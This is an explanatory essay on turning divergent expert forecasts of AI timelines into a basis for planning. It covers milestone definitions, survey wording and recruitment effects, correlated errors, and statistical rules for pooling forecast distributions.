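# Turning a spread of expert AI forecasts into a basis for planning

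## The forecasts planners face and what a summary must do

AI researchers, company leaders, economists and professional forecasters try to predict when AI will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, or how capable it will be at a given date. Governments, firms, universities and charities use these forecasts to decide what to spend money on and how soon. The forecasts differ by decades, and most forecasters are unsure of their own answers. Planners therefore work from a summary of the forecasts, such as a combined probability distribution, a single date or a few scenarios.

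An official drafting a ten-year plan for a public agency in December 2026 needs either a year by which AI will do most office work or a level of AI to expect in 2036. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give early dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a panel polled in April and May. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance of human-level AI before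 2100 and, if it does come by then, a middle date of 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin in July 2026, fell in between with a median of 2038, but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Choosing one camp's forecast does not solve the official's problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case things take longer.

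### What the forecasts are about

Expert AI forecasts differ partly because their targets differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The last two sound nearly alike, but researchers' median forecasts for them were 69 years apart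 in a 2023 survey.

Forecasters can make such wording more precise. The Forecasting Research Institute panel uses "AGI" to mean a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

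A more precise milestone can be less relevant to a plan, however. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, prefers a looser threshold: AI capable enough to cause civilisation-scale changes, such as by taking over from humanity or doubling the rate of technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had crossed it. Ord answered that the purpose was to find the deadline for making AI safe. A checkable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it with that deadline. It would also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons. An agency planning its staffing could reasonably choose the jobs milestone, since its plan is about jobs.

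Forecasts also differ in which stage of AI progress they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it has measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains, but software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so forecasts for AI can't simply assume the same delay.

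### Dates and levels

Forecasters make a *timeline* by choosing a milestone and estimating its date, ideally with a probability for each year, and a *capability forecast* by choosing a date and estimating the level AI will have reached. The Forecasting Research Institute panel made both in one round, using a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a capability forecast, and gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, which is a timeline. The best score was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the median expert expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

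The form of forecast a planner needs depends on the decision. A planner ordering equipment for delivery in 2031 needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do that year, while one who must have safeguards ready before AI gains a particular capability needs a forecast of when that will happen.

An invented example shows how to read a timeline. One forecaster gives these chances for some milestone:

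| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 50% |
| 2042–2046 | 15% | 65% |
| 2047–2051 | 15% | 80% |
| 2052–2056 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2056, or never | 10% | |

The right-hand column is the *cumulative distribution*, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. Going the other way, from a probability to a year, gives the *quantiles*. The 10% quantile is 2031 and the 90% quantile is 2056. The 50% quantile, or *median*, is 2041, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The *mode*, the most likely single period, is 2032–2036. The *80% interval* runs from 2031 to 2056 and leaves a 10% chance on either side. The forecast has no average year because the last row includes some chance that the milestone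 never arrives. If asked for one date, this forecaster could honestly answer "the mid-2030s", based on the mode, or "2041", based on the median, from the same forecast.

Forecasts often come with a condition, and dropping it changes the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's quantiles for AGI are 2039 (25%), 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), but these assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the year with an even chance from 2050 to about 2057. This calculation treats the panel's medians as if one person held them all, which is only roughly right. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government considering a slowdown cannot read them as predictions of what will happen regardless of its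 decision.

### Which end is "upper"?

Officials and analysts often speak of the "upper range" of a set of forecasts, which can mean either fast or slow progress. High numbers mean fast progress in a capability forecast, but in a timeline they are late years and mean slow progress. A minister who asks for the upper range might receive "2056" from one analyst and a description of extremely capable systems in 2036 from another.

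The two kinds of forecast mirror each other exactly. Let *C(t)* be the highest capability that anyone has reached by year *t*, and *T(c)* the year in which AI first reaches level *c*. AI has reached *c* by year *t* precisely when the best capability by then is at least *c*, so

P(*T(c)* ≤ *t*) = P(*C(t)* ≥ *c*).

Suppose a forecaster's 90% quantile for AI capability in 2036 is some level *c*. The forecaster then gives a 10% chance that AI will be at or above that level in 2036, which makes 2036 the 10% quantile of the arrival date for *c*. A high quantile for capability therefore corresponds to a low quantile for arrival date. The term *fast end* avoids this confusion by referring to the forecasts of rapid progress in an *ensemble* (a set of forecasts of the same thing from different people, groups or models), whether they give high capability or early dates. "Upper range" is clear only when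 it means the fast end.

### Two kinds of spread

Forecasts spread out because each forecaster is unsure and because forecasters disagree with one another. Individual uncertainty is large even among people known for confidence. Ord broke down Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from before the November update by American presidential term. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project forecasters, put a 28% chance on transformative AI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. As for disagreement, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes company leaders who spoke of two to five years, and a survey of AI researchers whose individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years ahead.

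In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) separately measured how unsure each forecaster is and how much forecasters differ. They used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give whole distributions as well as single figures for growth, inflation and unemployment, and found that some respondents are persistently much less sure than others. For numerical forecasts with finite variance, the two quantities add up. If you pick a forecaster at random and draw a value from that person's distribution, the variance of the result equals the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. For AI forecasts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the total variation to individual uncertainty and half to disagreement. Their figure covers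 all the questions they put to the panel, so the split for any one timeline may differ.

A summary can leave out either part. Suppose the twenty forecasters on one panel all hold the distribution in the table above. On a second panel of twenty, each member is certain of one period: two say 2027–2031, five say 2032–2036, and so on down the table in the same proportions. Averaging the probabilities gives the same curve for both panels, and the middle of the individual medians is about 2041 in both. If an analyst reports only the range of medians, readers will see that the first panel agrees but not that each member is unsure. Reporting only the width of a typical member's interval would show the second panel's certainty without its disagreement. The difference matters to the official, who could learn something by asking the second panel's members for their reasons. The first panel's members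 already agree, so asking them would reveal little, and better knowledge has to come from new evidence.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Where probabilities are available, planners can treat the future as ordinary *risk* and choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. This is the action *a* that maximises Σ *p(s)* · *u(a, s)*, where *p(s)* is the probability of future *s* and *u(a, s)* is the value of the outcome of *a* in that future. An insurer with long records of house fires can set premiums this way. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) accept that this method is the only logically consistent one when its assumptions hold. They think the assumptions make sense for many short-term problems, where people have solid grounds for the probabilities.

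They reserve *deep uncertainty* for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, and how to value the outcomes. The phrase comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who applied it to climate policy, but the definition is their own. Frank Knight had already distinguished risk from uncertainty that quantifiable probabilities describe poorly in 1921.

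AI timelines meet all three parts of the definition. On models, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now speeding up AI progress at one leading company by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts. On probabilities, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. On values, they note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

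Lempert and colleagues had horizons of thirty years and more in mind, but their definition of deep uncertainty requires only that the parties disagree, so it also covers the fastest AI forecasts, which concern next year. Forecasters facing deep uncertainty still know something, for example from trends in computing power and investment. A planner can always average the experts' forecasts and treat the result as ordinary risk, which may be sensible for someone who decides alone and trusts the average. With many parties this tends to fail because, as Lempert and colleagues point out, each side will favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wants.

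### From question to decision

Choices made at any of several steps between the experts' forecasts and the official's plan can change that plan. Someone picks the milestone or the date, words the question and recruits the panel. An analyst combines the answers into one distribution and may shift or widen it if past forecasts have erred in a consistent direction. The analyst then reports a curve, a few quantiles or a single year, or works with the planners to write reference scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures that the organisation adopts as a common basis for planning. The planners decide how much weight to give the central values and the fast end of the distribution, and how to divide effort between early and late arrival. They test the plan against futures whose probabilities nobody agrees on, and they name in advance the developments that would make them reconsider it.

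## How questions and panels shape the spread

Part of the spread among expert forecasts comes from how they are collected. Much of the evidence for this comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. They received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. As the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2098, 56 years later.

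### Tasks or occupations

In every wave of the survey, respondents have forecast a later date for FAOL than for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, compared with 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 wave. The analysts combined the forecasts by fitting a smooth curve to the three points each respondent supplied and then averaging the curves.

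The two medians are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to carry out any occupation made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through these examples may have changed their expectations. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

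Sarma and colleagues, who wrote for decision-makers, misread the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional analysts made that mistake, some respondents probably did too, since they spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey.

The gap is much smaller at the early end. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Those ten years still matter to an official whose plan runs from 2027 to 2036, because the first date falls in the plan's first year and the second falls just after its end.

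The headline dates also moved far more than the dates for specific tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-chance year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Near-term tasks have less room to move, but a one-year shift is weak evidence for a 48-year revision. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, though Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

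### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the wording in a way that looks harmless. Half the respondents, picked at random, answer *fixed-probabilities* questions: they give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half answer *fixed-years* questions, giving the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Both kinds of answer are points on a cumulative distribution, so the two halves should produce roughly the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

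| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 20 years away. People asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave only 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so the difference comes from the wording rather than from who answered.

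The analysts' fitted curves show the same doubling, with an even chance of HLMI after 17 years (about 2040) under one wording and 34 years (about 2057) under the other. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047. Comparisons between waves are safer because AI Impacts uses both wordings every time. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the two wordings combined in 2022.

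Most of the disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. Among those who answered the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI, the 15th-percentile answer for the time until an even chance of HLMI was 7 years, and the 85th-percentile answer was 50 years. For FAOL, the same percentiles were 20 and 200 years. Researchers seem only partly aware of how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

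Adamczewski, who merges the task and occupation questions into a single estimate, found evidence that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date. The public impression of what AI researchers expect therefore rests mostly on the question that produced the earlier date.

### Who answers

When few people respond to a survey, those who do may differ from those who don't. In 2023 the organisers tried 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and AI Impacts puts the response rate among the rest at 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the resulting bias is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no strong views. Only about a tenth of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had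 particularly interested them, which limits how many could be AI safety specialists.

The organisers also looked up details of many people who had not replied. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but women took part at about 66% of the average rate and people who had taken their first degree in Asia at 84%. Because the Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, a fully representative sample would have produced a slightly earlier date.

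Such checks cannot cover people who were never invited. Staff at the leading AI companies publish less and less at the six venues, and the organisers of the 2024 wave think their sample probably under-represents these staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of their views. In its surveys, 91% of staff at Anthropic, one of those companies, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

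These figures suggest that the researchers' date would move earlier if more company staff took part, but they cannot show how far, because the comparison group there is the public. Anthropic's staff may know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, but people who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join such a company. The percentages fit either explanation, so they cannot show whether the earlier date would be more accurate.

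### A panel chosen for prominence

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, rather than writing to everyone who had published at certain venues. The 339 experts they report on include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, key technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The panelists answer monthly surveys and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three waves, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

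The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to about 60 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters largely agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, so the mix of professions on this panel probably has little effect on the overall answer.

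A much smaller pilot on a different question did find a difference. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the median answers as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. With groups that small, replacing a few participants could have changed either figure considerably.

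In results that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, superforecasters predicted slightly earlier dates than experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. For AI that completes eight-hour software tasks, the median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

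Because the panel keeps its members, the Institute can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in membership. In both 2025 and 2026, it asked the panel to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

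The panel's AGI date is hard to reconcile with the researcher survey. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows some failures and higher costs, so one would expect AGI to arrive before HLMI. Yet the panel's unconditional even-chance year is about 2057, 15 years after the researchers' 2042. The panel also answered more than a year after the researchers, when most forecasts were moving earlier. Its definition is stricter in requiring that the system be on sale and that most panellists agree it qualifies, but those steps are unlikely to take 15 years. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered, how the organisers worded the questions and how the analysts combined the answers.

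The wording of a question also led to a mistake in reporting the panel's forecasts of "rapid" progress. In 2025 the panellists estimated what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give that answer while seeing no chance of a majority. So would a forecaster who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and otherwise expected no one to. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its launch post. For its 2026 AGI question, the Institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. In that wave it also asked when rapid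 progress would arrive, but its June post gives no figure.

### Crowds, safety specialists and models

A planner's set of forecasts will usually include some from other sources too. 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. The groups have different weaknesses, so it matters how each formed its view.

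On prediction markets and public forecasting sites, people choose whether to take part and can usually see the current price or group forecast before adding their own. Seeing others' forecasts lets information spread quickly, but it also means that the forecasts are not all independent. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of both prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power in the 2030s.

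A survey about AI progress in 2025 shows how much recruitment can matter. It recruited 421 mostly junior forecasters through the social network X and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and Epoch AI notes that such views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Their median is 12 years earlier than that of the published researchers polled in December 2024, but recruitment cannot explain the whole gap because the two surveys also used different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes this survey's HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Someone who expects robots to lag behind software could honestly answer 2030 in one survey and 2042 in the other.

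Some experts will say the milestone has already been reached if its definition is loose enough. PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists.

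Explicit models put their assumptions in the open. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their original method relied on METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. They now see large weaknesses in it, including that nobody knows what task length corresponds to that milestone. They prefer to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If uplift is now *u*, the milestone requires *U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *D* years, the wait is

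*D* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

In an invented example, uplift must rise from 1.5 to 5, so its excess over 1 must grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. The milestone is 18 months away if each doubling takes six months, and three years away if each takes a year. An analyst can run such a formula thousands of times with varied inputs and get a smooth distribution. But every run assumes steady doubling, so the model should count as one member of the ensemble, however many runs it contains.

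### Fifty experts and three reports

Experts can rely on the same assumptions. Suppose fifty experts each average the forecasts in the same three reports, then add a small adjustment of their own. Averaging the fifty forecasts largely cancels the adjustments and leaves the average of the three reports, including whatever the reports got wrong. Adding another fifty experts who used the same reports would change the average very little.

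Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between any two forecasters' errors. If all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the average of *n* forecasts is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty experts are worth between eight and nine independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth slightly less than two, and a thousand would still be worth less than two.

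The AI Futures Project's November update is a clear case of forecasters relying on the same evidence. In August its forecasters reported that their timelines had hardly changed. In November all six authors settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues explain that a large part of their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. An analyst who enters the six forecasts separately is largely counting this one estimate six times, even though the forecasters may well be right to give it so much weight. If the true rate is near 1.3 times the historical one, all six forecasts are likely to be too early.

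Members of larger panels also draw on shared evidence. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, panellists who gave high chances often cited the same remark by the head of Google DeepMind.

Shared errors are hard to notice because they don't widen the spread. If every forecaster relies on a measurement that makes AI look two years closer than it is, every date moves two years earlier and the distances between the dates stay the same. When forecasters agree closely, a reader can't tell from the answers alone whether they reached the same answer independently or all read the same thing.

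### What later steps cannot repair

An analyst can correct some distortions by reweighting the answers. If Asian-educated researchers reply at 84% of the average rate, giving each of their answers about 1.2 times the normal weight restores their share. This works only if those who replied think like those who didn't, and it can't add the views of company staff who weren't invited.

An analyst also cannot find out later what respondents took "full automation of labour" to mean. Averaging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers gives a date between the two, but this is a correction only if the truth lies there. Surveying more researchers would give a more precise estimate of their average opinion, which may still be wrong. The band around the average HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of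 opinion.

Past forecasts can reveal errors that a whole group shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had forecast the slowest progress over the previous 18 months. Such a record can't directly test forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), because neither has happened yet.

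The official therefore has to deal with most of these problems when commissioning the forecast. The agency can define the milestone its plan depends on, split the panel in half at random, and give each half one of the two wordings. It can ask a few test respondents to think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts does, to learn how they understand the question. It can also invite company staff directly and ask every panellist which evidence moved their estimate most. If forty of fifty name the same METR figure, the agency would learn more by paying someone to check that figure than by recruiting fifty more experts.

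## Combining many distributions into one

A survey produces hundreds of separate forecasts, which its analysts want to combine into a single curve. AI Impacts' analysts first fit a curve to each researcher's three answers and then combine the curves. With many respondents, the type of curve fitted hardly matters, but the rule for combining the curves can move parts of the result by decades.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

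Analysts must convert answers in years and answers in probabilities to curves before averaging them together. They also need the curves to compare survey waves, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each wave.

The method dates from the 2016 survey. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains, its analysts fitted a *gamma distribution* to each respondent's answers and averaged the results, and Grace and colleagues did the same in 2023. The gamma distribution is a family of curves often used for waiting times. Its density *t* years from now is

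*f(t)* = *t*ᵏ⁻¹ · e^(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) · θᵏ),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

A gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so an analyst can make it pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150, perhaps because they expect either success soon or a very long stall. The gamma curve through the 10% and 50% points reaches 90% after about 35 years. An analyst could choose a compromise curve instead, but would need a way to decide which errors matter most.

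AI Impacts' analysts minimised the squared error, Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)², where *pᵢ* is the respondent's probability and *qᵢ* is the curve's probability for the same year. Adamczewski objects that this treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad at every probability, although a move from 90% to near certainty is a far bigger change of belief than one from 50% to 60%. One respondent in 2023 gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, raising the odds by a factor of 777. The worst fits matched two points closely but missed the 10% or 90% point badly.

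Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [*pᵢ* · log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) · log(1 − *qᵢ*)].

If the original probabilities are correct, replacing 90% with 99.98% raises expected squared error about as much as replacing 50% with 60%. But the first change raises expected log loss about 26 times as much as the second.

Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. He also tried curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly, and several other standard families. None of these changes moved the combined curve much. He doesn't fully understand why, though it probably helps that most of the original fits were acceptable.

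### Four rules

Let *Fᵢ(t)* be forecaster *i*'s probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*, and *wᵢ* that forecaster's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities:

*F(t)* = Σ *wᵢ* · *Fᵢ(t)*.

The *median* rule takes the middle probability for each year:

*F(t)* = median of *F₁(t)*, …, *Fₙ(t)*.

For the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together with the weights as powers, and converts the result back:

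*F(t)* / (1 − *F(t)*) = Π [*Fᵢ(t)* / (1 − *Fᵢ(t)*)]^*wᵢ*.

*Quantile averaging* works on years instead. If *Qᵢ(p)* is the year by which forecaster *i*'s probability reaches *p*, the combined year is

*Q(p)* = Σ *wᵢ* · *Qᵢ(p)*.

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for a given year, and quantile averaging averages the years by which they reach a given probability. Taking medians instead of averages gives the same combined distribution either way. With an odd number of forecasters, the median probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of them give at least 30% by 2040, which is also exactly when the median year for reaching 30% is 2040 or earlier.

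Suppose three forecasters give AI a 60%, 20% and 2% chance of reaching some milestone by 2036. The mean is 27.3% and the median 20%. The odds are 1.5, 0.25 and 0.0204. Their product is 0.00765, its cube root is 0.197, and 0.197/1.197 gives about 16.5%. Now suppose the most sceptical forecaster had answered 0.2% instead of 2%:

| Lowest forecast | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
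| 2% | 27.3% | 20% | 16.5% |
| 0.2% | 26.7% | 20% | 8.3% |

Only the geometric mean of odds changes much. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss should the milestone arrive by 2036, it is worth buying when the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. An official using the linear pool or the median would buy it in both cases, but one using the geometric mean of odds would buy it only in the first, because a single sceptic is more sceptical in the second.

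In a second example, two experts each give a whole timeline. The linear pool's 10% and 90% years below are based on straight lines between each expert's points, with A's probability reaching 100% by the 2060s and B's staying close to zero until 2029.

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2027 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Expert B | 2033 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Linear pool | about 2028 | 2033 | about 2068 |
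| Quantile averaging | 2030 | 2037 | 2054 |

The linear pool reaches 50% in 2033 because A's probability is then 90% and B's is 10%. Quantile averaging gives 2037, halfway between 2029 and 2045. For an official whose plan ends in 2036, the even-chance year falls within the plan under the linear pool but just after it under quantile averaging. The pool's 80% interval is also wider, covering about 40 years compared with 24 for quantile averaging.

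Quantile averaging also puts about a 32% chance on the years 2034 to 2041, more than either expert does. Expert A gives that period less than 10%, and Expert B gives it about 27%.

### Which rules the surveys use

Published AI forecasts use several of these rules, so their headline dates can differ because of the rule used as well as the experts' opinions. AI Impacts uses the linear pool. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, fits a curve to each respondent's answers and takes the median of each parameter. The AI Futures Project takes the median of its forecasters' medians. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its expert panel.

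Averaging years works badly in large surveys because nobody can give a date earlier than now, while late dates have almost no limit. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Adamczewski's tables of AI Impacts' 2023 data give a mean wait of 1,310 years and a median of 20 for an even chance of HLMI, and a mean of 784,000 years and a median of 70 for FAOL.

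### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski made four changes to the analysis of the 2023 survey. He merged the HLMI and FAOL questions into one milestone. He replaced the linear pool with the median and the gamma curves with ones that match every answer. He also showed how widely the respondents' curves varied. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. His results, next to those from the earlier method, are:

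| Milestone and method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined milestone, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI, gamma curves, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The FAOL median differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

Adamczewski rates the size of each change's effect but does not say how many years of the move from 2047 to 2073 each one accounts for. When he keeps the two questions separate, his method gives nearly the same median years as the original method, so merging the questions must account for almost all of the move.

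The median rule mainly affects the early and late ends. If Adamczewski had merged the questions but kept the linear pool, the 80% year would have fallen between 2110 and 2843, because an average of two curves lies between them. His 80% year is instead 2103. The median probably also pushed the 20% year later. For every milestone he plots, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones in the later years, so its curve is steeper.

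In the FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060, most respondents give a very low probability, and a minority who give high probabilities pull up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so the median can jump from one to the other if a few people change their minds.

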